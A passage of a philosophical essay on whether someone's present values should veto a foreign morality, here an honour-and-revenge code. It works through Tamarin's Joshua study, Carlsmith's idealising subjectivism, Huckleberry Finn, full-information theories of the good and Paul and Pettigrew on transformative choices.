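Kant's advice also assumes that people will keep to their moral judgement when an authority they respect contradicts it. The Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin collected some evidence on this in the 1960s. He gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story in which Joshua's army captures Jericho and kills everyone in it, "young and old", and asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. He gave another 168 children a nearly identical story about a General Lin, who founded a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago.

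Reports of the results differ. Yudkowsky repeats the figures from Hartung's *Love Thy Neighbor* (1995). Mondoweiss' *A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015), which draws on Tamarin's own 1973 book, gives a slightly lower rate of approval for Joshua.

| | Total approval | Partial approval or disapproval | Total disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua, according to Mondoweiss | 60% | 20% | 20% |
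| Joshua, according to Hartung | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| General Lin, according to both | 7% | 18% | 75% |

In both sets of figures, most of the children approved of a massacre when Joshua committed it, but hardly any approved when a stranger committed the same massacre. Yudkowsky concluded that the word "God" can work as an off-switch for people's morality, and warned his readers that they might have similar switches.

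But General Lin also acted on a god's command. In the story, which Vallely (1997) reproduces in *How Joshua claimed a 20th-century victim*, the Chinese war-god appears to Lin in a dream and orders him to kill everyone because they belong to other religions. So a god's command wasn't enough to win the children's approval. Joshua also had the advantage that the children believed in his God, regarded his people as their ancestors, and had learned about him at school as a hero. Tamarin's comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

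The children's explanations, some of which Hartung quotes, suggest that several of these factors mattered. One child said that God had promised the Israelites the land and given them permission to conquer it. Others worried that the Israelites would otherwise have mixed with the people who lived there and learned their bad ways. This second group may have been acting on loyalty to their own people, without any authority overriding their values. Some of the children who disapproved had reasons other than mercy. One thought Joshua should have spared the animals so that the Israelites could keep them.

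The two groups of children may also have differed from the start. The General Lin group all came from one school in Tel Aviv, while the Joshua group came from many kinds of school, whose pupils gave widely varying answers, according to Mondoweiss. About a third of the pupils from two left-wing kibbutzim totally approved of Joshua, compared with 95 per cent of the boys at a religious school. But even a third is far more than the 7 per cent in the General Lin group, so the difference in schools probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

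Tamarin also asked whether it would be good for the Israeli army to treat a captured Arab village as Joshua had treated Jericho. According to Hartung, nearly half of the children who totally approved of Joshua also approved of this, but the rest did not extend their approval to the present. One girl disapproved of Joshua because the Bible forbids killing, yet thought the army would be right to do the same. Her objection came from scripture, and hostility to an enemy overcame it.

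Thinking about God does not always make people harsher towards outsiders, either. Vridar's *Putting in a good word for God* (2015) describes a study in which participants judged whether a man could be killed to save five children, who were either Palestinian or Jewish Israeli. Many were more willing to approve when the children were Palestinian, but fewer showed this preference when they answered from Allah's perspective. In later studies in Fiji and Israel, Pasek and colleagues (2020) found that people thought God valued the lives of outsiders more than they did.

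Tamarin's study is therefore better evidence that people judge a killing by who does it than that authority stops them from judging. That should still worry Ana, who has spent two years hearing about her hosts' heroes. She could test herself as Tamarin tested his subjects, by retelling a feud with the names changed. If she admires a killing by her host's grandfather but not the same killing by a stranger in another country, her admiration probably comes from love for her hosts and not from anything she has learned about what the people killed deserved.

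### The helium case

Whether the foreign morality could be right even if nothing in Ana responds to it depends on what moral truth is. Carlsmith compares three views by imagining that we discover an overriding duty to produce as much helium as possible, something no human has ever cared about. He asks whether we could understand everything about the universe, including this duty, and still see nothing in helium worth pursuing.

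On one view, which Carlsmith calls externalist realism, what we should do is a fact about the world, and we could understand that fact without caring about it. Humanity would then be a bit like someone who knows that other people feel pain and isn't bothered by it. Some of us might still build helium plants out of duty, or try to raise our children to like helium.

If this view is correct and revenge is right, Ana's existing values have no authority to block it. She ought to take revenge even if she never sees the point of it. A realist of this kind could tell her that her motives are faulty and that she should try to repair them. But it is hard to see how she could discover these faults, since she would have to rely on moral judgements they had shaped.

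On a second view, internalist realism, the duty to make helium would also be a fact independent of us, but anyone who fully understood it would come to love helium, so wiser aliens could patiently persuade us. Carlsmith finds this view the most intuitively attractive kind of realism, but he doesn't know how it could work. Facts don't usually motivate us unless they connect with something we already want, and this one would have to change what we want without such a connection.

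On this view, if Ana understood everything about honour and still saw no value in it, she could conclude that the elders were wrong. But while her understanding is incomplete, her resistance might only mean that she has more to learn. She would have good reason both to put off the oath and to keep listening.

On the third view, internalist anti-realism, what we should do depends on what we already care about, corrected by full understanding. Nothing we care about would lead us to produce helium, even with full understanding, so we could have no duty to produce it. If full understanding would leave Ana's commitment to mercy intact, and that commitment would still condemn revenge, then revenge is wrong for her, and nothing outside her could make it right. Of the three views, this one gives a veto the strongest support. But the veto comes from what Ana would care about if she understood everything,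 and her present values are only a guide to that. The view also protects other agents' values in the same way. It implies that an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips should make them even if it has to kill someone, much as Caligula should go on torturing people.

The second and third views rule out the possibility that Ana ought to live by a morality that would not move her even if she understood everything. Carlsmith cares more about this possibility than about whether realism is true. He imagines waking up in hell, where demons tell him that God wants him to stay in his cage. On the second and third views, he would wholeheartedly agree with whatever he ought to do, whether submit or escape, if he understood his situation. On the first view, he might have to submit forever and never be able to see why.

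In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues against the first view with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. If you think beavers are white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, you aren't thinking about beavers, so you don't have false beliefs about them. Similarly, if nothing we believe about right and wrong applies to the duty to make helium, it is unclear why we should call it a moral duty. The honour morality passes this test easily, since the elders agree with Ana about promises, guests and children.

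A reader replied that we may be unable to recognise a morality without using our intuitions, but those intuitions could be just as arbitrary as the tablet's commands. Our intuitions came from our genes and the commands came from a stone, and we didn't choose either. This seems right, but showing that Ana's values are arbitrary wouldn't give her a reason to adopt equally arbitrary ones.

### Making a morality wrong and showing that it is wrong

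Ana's values might make revenge wrong for her, or they might only be evidence that it is wrong. The difference is like the one between wedding vows and a guest's memory of them. The vows make the couple married, while the guest's memory is only evidence that they are, and she might have the wrong couple in mind.

If Carlsmith's third view is correct, the values she would have with full understanding make revenge wrong for her. If either kind of realism is correct, her values are at most evidence, and only if they are somehow connected to the truth. A commenter on *Is Morality Given?* denied that there is such a connection, arguing that evolution, game theory and the spread of ideas fully explain why murder seems wrong to us, so it would seem wrong whatever the moral facts were. Vavova replied to such arguments that nobody can tell whether their upbringing or evolution misled them without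 relying on some moral beliefs.

Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a robot whose values are only evidence. Its designers have made it assume that an envelope buried inside Mount Everest contains the correct ranking of all possible worlds. The robot has something like desires, but it uses them only as clues to what is in the envelope. If it learns that its desires have no connection with the envelope, it has no evidence about the ranking. If it learns that there is probably no envelope, it looks for money to search for envelopes in hidden dimensions rather than falling back on its desires.

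Carlsmith doubts that he is like this. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, and then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He would still free it. Ana, having learned the same thing, would presumably bandage a wounded boy without first asking what her pity was evidence of. This suggests that her mercy is more than an opinion about what some outside standard requires, although an externalist could say it doesn't show that she would have any reason to help him.

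### How far evidence can move a conviction

Suppose, though, that Ana's conviction is only evidence. We can then work out how much weight it should have against a source that contradicts it. Say she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain cruel act is right. She then consults a source that is correct 95 per cent of the time, whatever the answer is, and it says the act is right.

Imagine 10,000 cases like this. The act is right in 100 of them, and the source calls it right in 95 of those. It is wrong in the other 9,900, and the source mistakenly calls it right in 495 of those. So the source calls the act right 590 times and is correct 95 times, or about 16 per cent of the time. Ana should still think the act is probably wrong, but her confidence should fall from 99 per cent to 84.

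A second source of the same quality would change the picture if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

| Ana's initial credence that the act is right | After one source says so | After two independent sources say so |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 27% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

Only the top row works like an absolute veto. If Ana starts at zero, no amount of evidence will move her, even if she is wrong. In every other row, her conviction carries weight, but enough evidence can overcome it. A good enough source could overcome even a very strong conviction, though it may look like a veto because Ana will never meet such a source.

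She also has to avoid counting mercy twice. She started at 1 per cent because of her commitment to mercy. If she works out that the chance is now 78 per cent and then refuses to believe it because mercy forbids the act, she is using the same evidence again. She could do this consistently only if she thought mercy makes the act wrong for her.

The argument depends heavily on the 95 per cent figure, which Kant's Abraham would question. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the source is as good as people say, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a fraud that would call the act right regardless of whether it was. If the source calls the act right, her credence that the act is right should rise from 1 per cent to only about 4, while her credence that the source is a fraud should rise from 20 per cent to 81. The verdict is therefore much stronger evidence about the source than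 about the act. Abraham could reasonably treat a voice telling him to kill his son in the same way.

She would have to be fair about it, however. If she trusts an elder less every time he disagrees with her, and never trusts him more when he turns out to have been right, she will end up trusting only people who already share her values, and the slaveholder could discredit every abolitionist in the same way.

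Believing that an act is probably right may not be enough to justify doing it. Suppose wrongly killing a man is five times as bad as wrongly letting him live. Ana should then refuse until she is more than five-sixths (about 83 per cent) sure that revenge is right, so even two independent sources that raised her confidence to 78 per cent wouldn't be enough. But an elder wouldn't accept that ratio. He might think that failing a murdered brother is the worse mistake, and the two moralities have no common scale for comparing the two mistakes.

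### Huckleberry Finn

So far, Ana's values have all seemed to favour mercy. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) is about someone whose values conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy who grew up among slaveholders, is helping Jim escape from slavery on a raft down the Mississippi. As they get close to free territory, Jim talks about buying his wife and children, or having someone steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck is horrified, because the owner has never done him any harm. He also has a guilty conscience because Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has been good to Huck.

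Huck decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe and meets two men looking for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He finds he can't tell them the truth and says Jim is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong through weakness, but he realises he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong.

For Huck, abolition is a foreign morality, and he never adopts it. He goes on believing that helping Jim is a kind of theft. Whether his existing values should have vetoed what he did depends on whether we go by his moral judgments, which required turning Jim in, or by what he cares about, which counted against it. Reflective endorsement gives the wrong result here, because whenever Huck examines his feeling for Jim, he condemns it.

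Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals in 1943 that they had stayed decent men while carrying out mass murder. Bennett thinks Himmler felt at least some sympathy for the victims and was proud of overcoming it for the sake of his principles. If Himmler had given his sympathy a veto over those principles, it would have stopped him.

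Bennett recommends that we use our sympathies to check our principles and sometimes revise the principles as a result. That would give sympathy fairly heavy weight, but he doesn't conclude that it should always override principle. A frightened child may cling to his mother and scream when she tries to hand him to a doctor, and she should hand him over even though all her feelings are against it.

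Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks Huck's reluctance is more than a feeling. Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim and has come to see him as a human being much like himself, although he has no theory that would let him say so. On Arpaly's reading, he is responding to the fact that makes slavery wrong. If that is correct, his reluctance was better evidence than his conscience, and he would have been right to trust it even though he couldn't defend it.

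We know that Huck's sympathy was right because we already know that slavery is wrong. Bennett admits that when he calls a morality bad, he can mean only that he deeply disapproves of its principles. A slaveholder could read the same story as the sad case of a boy whose soft heart led him to rob a kind old woman.

Sympathy doesn't always lead to mercy, either. Huck has Jim beside him on the raft, while Miss Watson is far away. In the valley, Ana might be sitting with a woman whose son has just been shot and who is asking who will answer for it. The man who did it would be a stranger on the other side of the hill. Ana would still believe that revenge is wrong, but all her feelings would push her to help the woman get it.

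## Whether a better-informed self may overrule the present one

Ana's sympathies might favour mercy one evening and revenge the next, depending on whom she has sat with. Before answering the elders, she could ask what she would want if she knew everything relevant and could picture all of it as vividly as she pictures that woman's grief. Many philosophers think the answer to such a question determines what is good for a person. If they are right, a better-informed Ana has the authority to overrule the present one.

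### The case for deferring

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) describes someone who wants to see a man hanged and loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. The later attitude seems better, and the new information seems to be the reason. Full-information accounts, which Loeb ends up rejecting, generalise from cases like this. On these accounts, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully understood, in imagination as well as in thought, your situation and the lives open to you. Connie Rosati calls this better-informed version of you your Ideal Advisor in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In Peter Railton's version, what counts is what the advisor would want you, as you are now, to want. For example, she knows the way home and doesn't need a map, but she would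 want you to have one.

Most of these accounts are about well-being, or how well a person's life goes for her, and a morality may ask Ana to sacrifice some of that. Carlsmith discusses a broader view, idealising subjectivism, which covers anything a person might value. It can be stated like this:

Something is valuable for its own sake, relative to an agent, if and only if the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure, and it has this value because the agent would have those attitudes.

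Evaluative attitudes include desires, commitments and judgements. The procedure might give A more information, a better imagination or more consistent opinions. "Relative to A" means that the value gives A reasons to act, whether or not it gives them to anyone else. The clause beginning with "because" excludes realists, who could otherwise accept the definition because they think a fully informed person would notice the value that was already there.

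Two of Carlsmith's cases show how, on this view, people's present values can be mistaken. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in. If she realised this, she would reject her enthusiasm.

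Alfred wanted a conscious animal to be happy and picked the wrong object, so his mistake is close to a mistake about means. Betty may have no false beliefs about her cause, which could be an excellent one. She cares about it for its own sake, but would give it up if she learned why she cares about it.

Ana could be in Betty's position. Suppose the grandmother who taught her mercy actually charged the deserters she hid and turned away those who couldn't pay. If learning this would make Ana stop caring about mercy, then according to idealising subjectivism, mercy has no authority over her decision even now, while she still believes the family story. If she would be sad for a week but go on being merciful, the discovery doesn't count against mercy's authority.

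The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues against skipping the idealisation. If an act were wrong for you whenever you disapproved of it, you could never be mistaken about right and wrong, and further thought about them would be pointless.

### What information is supposed to improve

David Enoch argues that subjectivists aren't entitled to this correction. You put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Realists can treat Ana's attitudes like the watch, but subjectivists think attitudes make things valuable, so it is unclear what they are trying to get right by improving those attitudes. Enoch suspects they idealise only because their theory would otherwise have embarrassing implications.

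Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a person can be right or wrong about what the options would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you can have her clear her palate between flavours and taste them in a different order, without any idea which flavour ought to win. Similarly, if Ana wants a life of honour because of the sagas she read at home, she wants the life in the sagas. A desire she formed after seeing the debts and the funerals would be more truly a desire for the life she would get. Enoch disputes this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

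Sobel's reply seems right but incomplete, because it is hard to know how much to improve a person. Noggle (1999) describes a slippery slope in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*. Cathy would love a cat but falsely believes she is allergic, so we correct her belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we add information. Someone else knows all about opera but can't want to go until he has heard some, so we add experience. Another person is too shy to enjoy being a comedian, so we remove the shyness. Each step looks reasonable, but by the end we are changing people's characters, and we need to know which characters are the right ones. Noggle points out that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and a business degree if he became more worldly.

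An elder could say that Ana's mercy is like the comedian's shyness, a trait that keeps her from enjoying a life that would suit her, but Ana could say the same about the elder's pride.

### An advisor who cares about other things

Rosati's first objection is that what is good for a person must connect with something she cares about, and her advisor's wishes may not. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself loves it. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and so would probably want her to be more tactful. But if the actual person has no empathy, she may not care.

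To understand a life of honour fully, Ana's advisor would have to feel the shame of an unanswered insult as the elders feel it, without wishing to be rid of it. She might then recommend the oath. Ana could believe that her advisor would recommend it and still say "So what?" The philosopher Mark Johnston thought people could say this to an ideal observer without showing contempt for reason.

Sobel thinks people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice because the desires she would form on hearing it seemed alien to her. But the visitor already wanted a good meal. Ana doesn't now want revenge, so if someone tells her that after enough experience she would want to avenge a death, she may take this as a warning.

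Rosati also argues that full-information accounts can't properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motivations, and someone's personal ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the ideals are already among the motivations. This seems correct. If Ana wishes she were someone who would risk her life for her household, that wish is one of the things an informed Ana would start from.

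But information might also change her ideals. Beaulieu argues that the changes a full-information account requires are beneficial, so the informed self keeps its authority. It is hard to say what makes them beneficial. If Ana's good is whatever her informed self would want, then any change that produces the informed self will seem beneficial by that standard, including one she now dreads. If we judge the changes by her present ideals instead, the informed self has authority only as long as it stays faithful to those ideals.

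### Lives that need opposite sensibilities

Rosati also doubts that there could be such an advisor, who would have to appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Comparing liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because trying one doesn't change your tastes. But Norlin describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life cultivates sensibilities that a person would have to suppress in the other. To appreciate both fully, the advisor would have to change character so completely between them that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

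Ana's choice is similar. Appreciating a merciful life involves being horrified by a revenge killing, while appreciating an honourable one involves finding the same killing fitting. She might have each reaction on different days, but it is hard to see how she could have both wholeheartedly and then compare them.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) also argued that the approach was unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, reconstructs his argument around two ways an advisor could learn about lives by living them. A serial advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all, but if she remembers earlier first kisses, she can't experience a first kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone would. An amnesiac advisor forgets each life before starting the next, which keeps earlier memories from changing later experiences but leaves her with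 verdicts from several different people. Ana might prefer honour just after living by honour, but mercy just after living by mercy. Recovering both memories wouldn't settle which verdict she should accept.

An advisor may even lose the ability to value some things because she knows so much. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations we remove when we imagine an ideal advisor help shape our capacity to value as we do. Ana's neighbours admire a man who risks his life for his dead brother. Someone who already knew how every feud would end could never take such a risk, and might struggle to see why it was admirable.

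These arguments may ask too much of the advisor. Norlin says Rosati shows that imagining the advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that the advisor is impossible. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument requires an advisor who never makes mistakes, which no ethical system could provide. In a 2006 thesis that Gwern summarises, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa's thesis argues that an advisor could assess a life without taking up its point of view. Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible theory of well-being, though he still thought the objections were serious.

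A rough ranking is good enough for many choices. As one reader of Gwern's post observed, we can tell that a day with a good book is better than a day under attack from angry baboons. A rough ranking helps less with mercy and honour, because the two moralities disagree about how much the satisfactions of a life of revenge count for. Learning about that life without taking up its point of view doesn't settle the disagreement, and neither would a more precise ranking.

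### A veto over the procedure

Rosati gives a special role to what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Ana could meet these conditions without becoming someone else, perhaps on a quiet afternoon some weeks after the last funeral, once she has asked her neighbours everything she can think of. Rosati doesn't conclude that people should always follow whatever desires they have.

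In a later paper, *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposes a two-part test. Something can be good for a person only if she would care about it, on her own behalf, under suitable conditions. Conditions are suitable only if the actual person, in ordinary optimal conditions, would care about what she would want under them. So a philosopher can't impose an idealisation on Ana that doesn't matter to her.

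Under Rosati's test, Ana's present values have a veto over the procedure for reaching a judgement, but not over its result. Suppose she decides, on her quiet afternoon, that she would trust the judgement she would reach after another year, spent half in the valley and half at home, talking to widows from both sides of a feud. She would not trust what she concluded while lonely or in debt to her hosts, so if she would want the oath when lonely, that has no bearing on her good. But if the year she approved of would leave her wanting the oath, the test gives her no reason to reject that result just because it favours honour.

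This division is appealing because it protects her from strangers' ideas of improvement while letting her discover that she was wrong. But it is hard to maintain if she can foresee the result. Someone might tell her that nearly everyone who spends such a year comes to favour honour. If she may then withdraw her approval for that reason, she effectively has a veto over the result as well. Otherwise, we need to explain why her approval counts only while she doesn't know where the procedure leads.

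The test also protects people whose values are bad. A slaveholder might care, on a calm day, about what he would think after a year of living as his slaves do, and that could lead him to free them. But another slaveholder might be just as calm and not care. Rosati's proposal is about what is good for him, so it doesn't imply that he may keep his slaves. It would imply this only if we extended it to what he ought to do, which we would have to do to answer Ana's whole question.

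Noggle protects the present self more directly. He distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who she is from her more peripheral ones, and bases well-being on this account of the self. If mercy is one of Ana's central concerns, an advisor without it would be too different from her to say what makes her life go well. But this too is a theory of well-being, and Noggle says accepting it doesn't commit anyone to subjectivism about morality. Ana could be right to adopt the honour morality even if she would lose part of herself by doing so.

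### Galaxy Joe

Full information may change a person much more than these examples suggest. Carlsmith says that idealising subjectivism has been something like his best guess about the nature of value, but he doubts that an ordinary human being could take in all the relevant facts. He therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computer brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. In it, complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, whose appeal he can see, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be an absurdly serious mistake.

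Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced him. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he is missing, or has become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith.

Whether to trust a better-informed self would be easier to settle for a machine programmed to make paperclips. Its designers could give it more knowledge, check that its goal was unchanged, and trust its advice about paperclips. Human values aren't written down in one place. We have a tangle of desires, habits and opinions, and idealising subjectivists work out what it amounts to by asking what we would want if we were better informed. They can't require this procedure to preserve our true values, because on their view our true values are whatever it produces.

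Carlsmith also asks us to imagine giving full information to a dog. If you were deciding whether to put your dog down, you probably wouldn't feel bound by the opinion of a godlike intelligence that had once been your dog. It isn't obvious why your own galaxy-sized successor should have more authority over you.

An Ana who had understood every feud and every court in history might recommend something that neither the present Ana nor the elders could make sense of. The present Ana has been assuming that her better-informed self would choose between mercy and honour. If the recommendation were neither, she would have to decide whether to trust that self.

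### Choosing the idealisation

A blow to the head could also change what Ana values, so idealising subjectivists have to say which procedures count as idealisation. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, and by the attitudes she would have if idealised.

If we ignore Ana's attitudes, full information is the most natural choice, because she would have nothing left to learn. But the order in which she learns things may affect what she ends up valuing. If she hears the widow before she reads about a wrongful hanging in her own city, she might come to favour revenge. If she reads about the hanging first, she might not, even though she ends up knowing the same facts.

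Full information also doesn't settle what she should do when her values conflict. Carlsmith argues that if she can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, she can't work it out from all of them either. She needs something more, and whatever she adds seems to favour one side. For example, philosophers often ask what a person would want in a cool hour, but an elder might say that people can judge an insult properly only while it still stings. If there is no independent truth about revenge, calm judgments about it are no more accurate than angry ones.

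Letting many informed Anas vote has the same problem. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 favour the oath. Under majority rule she should take it, but if a change of morality needs a two-thirds majority, she should refuse. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much protection her existing values should have, which is the question she wanted the vote to settle.

Ana could instead use her actual attitudes to choose the procedure, much as Rosati suggests. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about revenge. She might trust solitary reflection one day, then prefer the shared judgement of a grieving household a few days later.

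It also gives some of her attitudes power over the rest without explaining why. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most idealisations would remove the cruel desire and keep the wish. Even if we welcome this, Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies, since the wish is only another desire.

Idealisation was supposed to let Ana's values be mistaken, but her opinions about procedures would now be beyond criticism. Some people would endorse a procedure that locked in their beliefs before they had learned much. People also sometimes reject a procedure because of its conclusions. If Ana found that her favourite way of balancing principles against intuitions would make her give up mercy, she might reasonably decide that the method was flawed.

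It is circular to say that such people would choose a better procedure if they were better informed. Ana would have to ask an idealised version of herself which idealisation is right, but she can't know which idealised version to ask until she knows which idealisation is right. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting procedure.

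Ana could look for a way of changing her values that she would endorse afterwards, but this is too easy to find. Someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her regard the process as seeing the light. Her approval afterwards isn't enough to tell persuasion from brainwashing, and what would be enough is a separate question.

Adding more checking doesn't help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies taking a thousand years to check each step. He can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. In ordinary life we stop checking when it takes too much effort, but here the procedure is supposed to define what is valuable, so any stopping point seems arbitrary.

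### Choosing whom to trust

The different procedures might all lead to similar conclusions, or at least overlap on some. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible informed selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. If every remotely plausible version of Ana would refuse to kill a child in a feud, she has a good reason to refuse too, even if she doesn't know which version is ideal.

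One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a person with firm convictions can lose something she thinks worth fighting for by following a somewhat arbitrary procedure. So deferring to a better-informed self could be risky for Ana, even if she gains when the procedures converge and no answer is better than any other when they don't. The reader suggested using cautious procedures that fill in what a person is unsure of and leave her convictions alone. Ana could let an informed self advise her on how to answer an insult in public without putting her refusal to kill at risk.

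Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over us unless we give it some. A friend of his worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every idealization procedure leads to it. If the friend would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. We can treat Galaxy Joe and the other hypothetical selves as advisors and choose how far to trust each of them.

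Carlsmith's view implies that Ana's existing values have a veto only if she decides to give them one. If an informed Ana recommends the oath, the present Ana can refuse, and nobody can show that she was bound to obey. But she is also free to side with the informed Ana against mercy, and that needn't be a mistake, as it would have to be if her existing values had a veto.

She still has to decide on some basis. If she decides by mercy alone, she will trust only merciful advisors, and mercy will have a veto in practice. But she also values her hosts' friendship and respects people who know more than she does, and these values might favour listening to an advisor who disagrees with her about killing. Carlsmith says that choices like this create a standard rather than conform to one, and are therefore in a sense infallible. He admits he has no worked-out explanation of how they could avoid being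 arbitrary. The slaveholder can make such a choice too. If he can't be mistaken in making it, we are close to the view that *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* rejected because it makes reflection pointless.

Ana's informed self could still correct her about a great deal. Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value. If Ana is considering supporting a revenge killing to end a feud, and her informed self knows the killing will start another feud, she should listen. If the informed self then adds that a dead man's brother owes him a killing anyway, Ana can ask why, and the answer may mean nothing to her.

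## Weighing present values against those one will have later

Ana can ignore the advice of a better-informed self who will never exist, but she can less easily ignore the woman she will become if she takes the oath. That woman might live with the results of Ana's decision for forty years in the valley, and she would probably be glad that Ana had joined. But if Ana went home instead, her older, still merciful self would probably be glad of that.

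### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us things we could not learn any other way, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. Others change what we care about most. Paul focuses on experiences that do both, such as becoming a parent. In her best-known example, you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say that they love it but that no human can understand what it is like. Your present dislike of drinking blood is a poor guide to whether you would enjoy being a vampire, because you would lose that dislike.

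*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) illustrates the problem with a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He has close friends and helps to run an evening club for disabled adults, and he prefers that life to a parent's. But he knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child so much that he would prefer being a parent. According to decision theory, he should choose the option he prefers, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use his present preference or the one he would have after adopting.

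When a man is deciding whether to adopt a child, neither his present values nor those he would have as a parent seem to have the authority to settle the question. If he goes by his present values, he judges parenthood without knowing what it is like, and by standards he would soon give up as a parent. But he will have a parent's values only if he has already adopted.

Not knowing our later values may be the easier problem, because we can treat it like any other uncertainty. If Ana thinks she is equally likely to end up rating life under the oath at 6 or 12, she can use the average, 9. Paul objects that someone who decides this way, relying on reports of how other people turned out, isn't really making the choice her own. She suggests asking whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become. This seems a reasonable way to decide whether to become a parent, but curiosity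 about life as a vampire is a poor reason to start drinking blood.

Ana also knows more about the life she is considering than Paul's would-be vampire does. She has lived among people who hold the honour morality and can feel an insult as they do. Her harder problem is that she and the woman she would become disagree about killing.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle such choices by predicting how they will feel afterwards. It seems sensible, for example, to go for a run because you'll be glad you did. In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked why similar reasoning sometimes goes badly wrong. Pettigrew discusses a related case in a 2018 draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different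 child, who will face no such risk. She plainly should wait, even though if she conceives now, she will love her child, prefer having had that child to having had any other, and be glad she didn't wait.

Harman argues that love for a particular person can make it reasonable to be glad about a choice that was a mistake. Deborah would not be deceiving herself if she felt glad when she looked at her daughter. But her gladness would come from an attachment that the choice had created, so she can't use it beforehand as a reason for the choice.

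The same could happen to Ana. Ten years after the oath she might have a husband and daughter in the valley, and be glad she had stayed. Her gladness would show that she loved them, but not that a man has a duty to avenge his brother by killing.

Pettigrew thinks the reasoning also makes the wrong comparison. Suppose, as before, that keeping her values scores 8 and converting scores 3 by Ana's present values, while by the honour morality they score 2 and 9. If she converts, she will score her new life 9 and the one she gave up 2, and be glad she converted. If she goes home with her values unchanged, she will score her life 8 and the alternative 3, and be glad of that too. Pettigrew thinks the relevant comparison is between the 9 and the 8, the scores each later self would give her own life. Ana's present view of both lives also matters, and the prediction that she will be glad leaves it out.

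He illustrates this with two pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. The other makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. You should take the first pill because you will be eating something you love, even though you will wish you had chocolate ice cream instead.

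Someone else can also cause a person's later gladness. Drawing on a paper by Paul and Cass Sunstein, Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. When he finds out, he says he is happy about it, because the child is now the most important thing in his life. It would be odd to think his happiness justifies what the government did.

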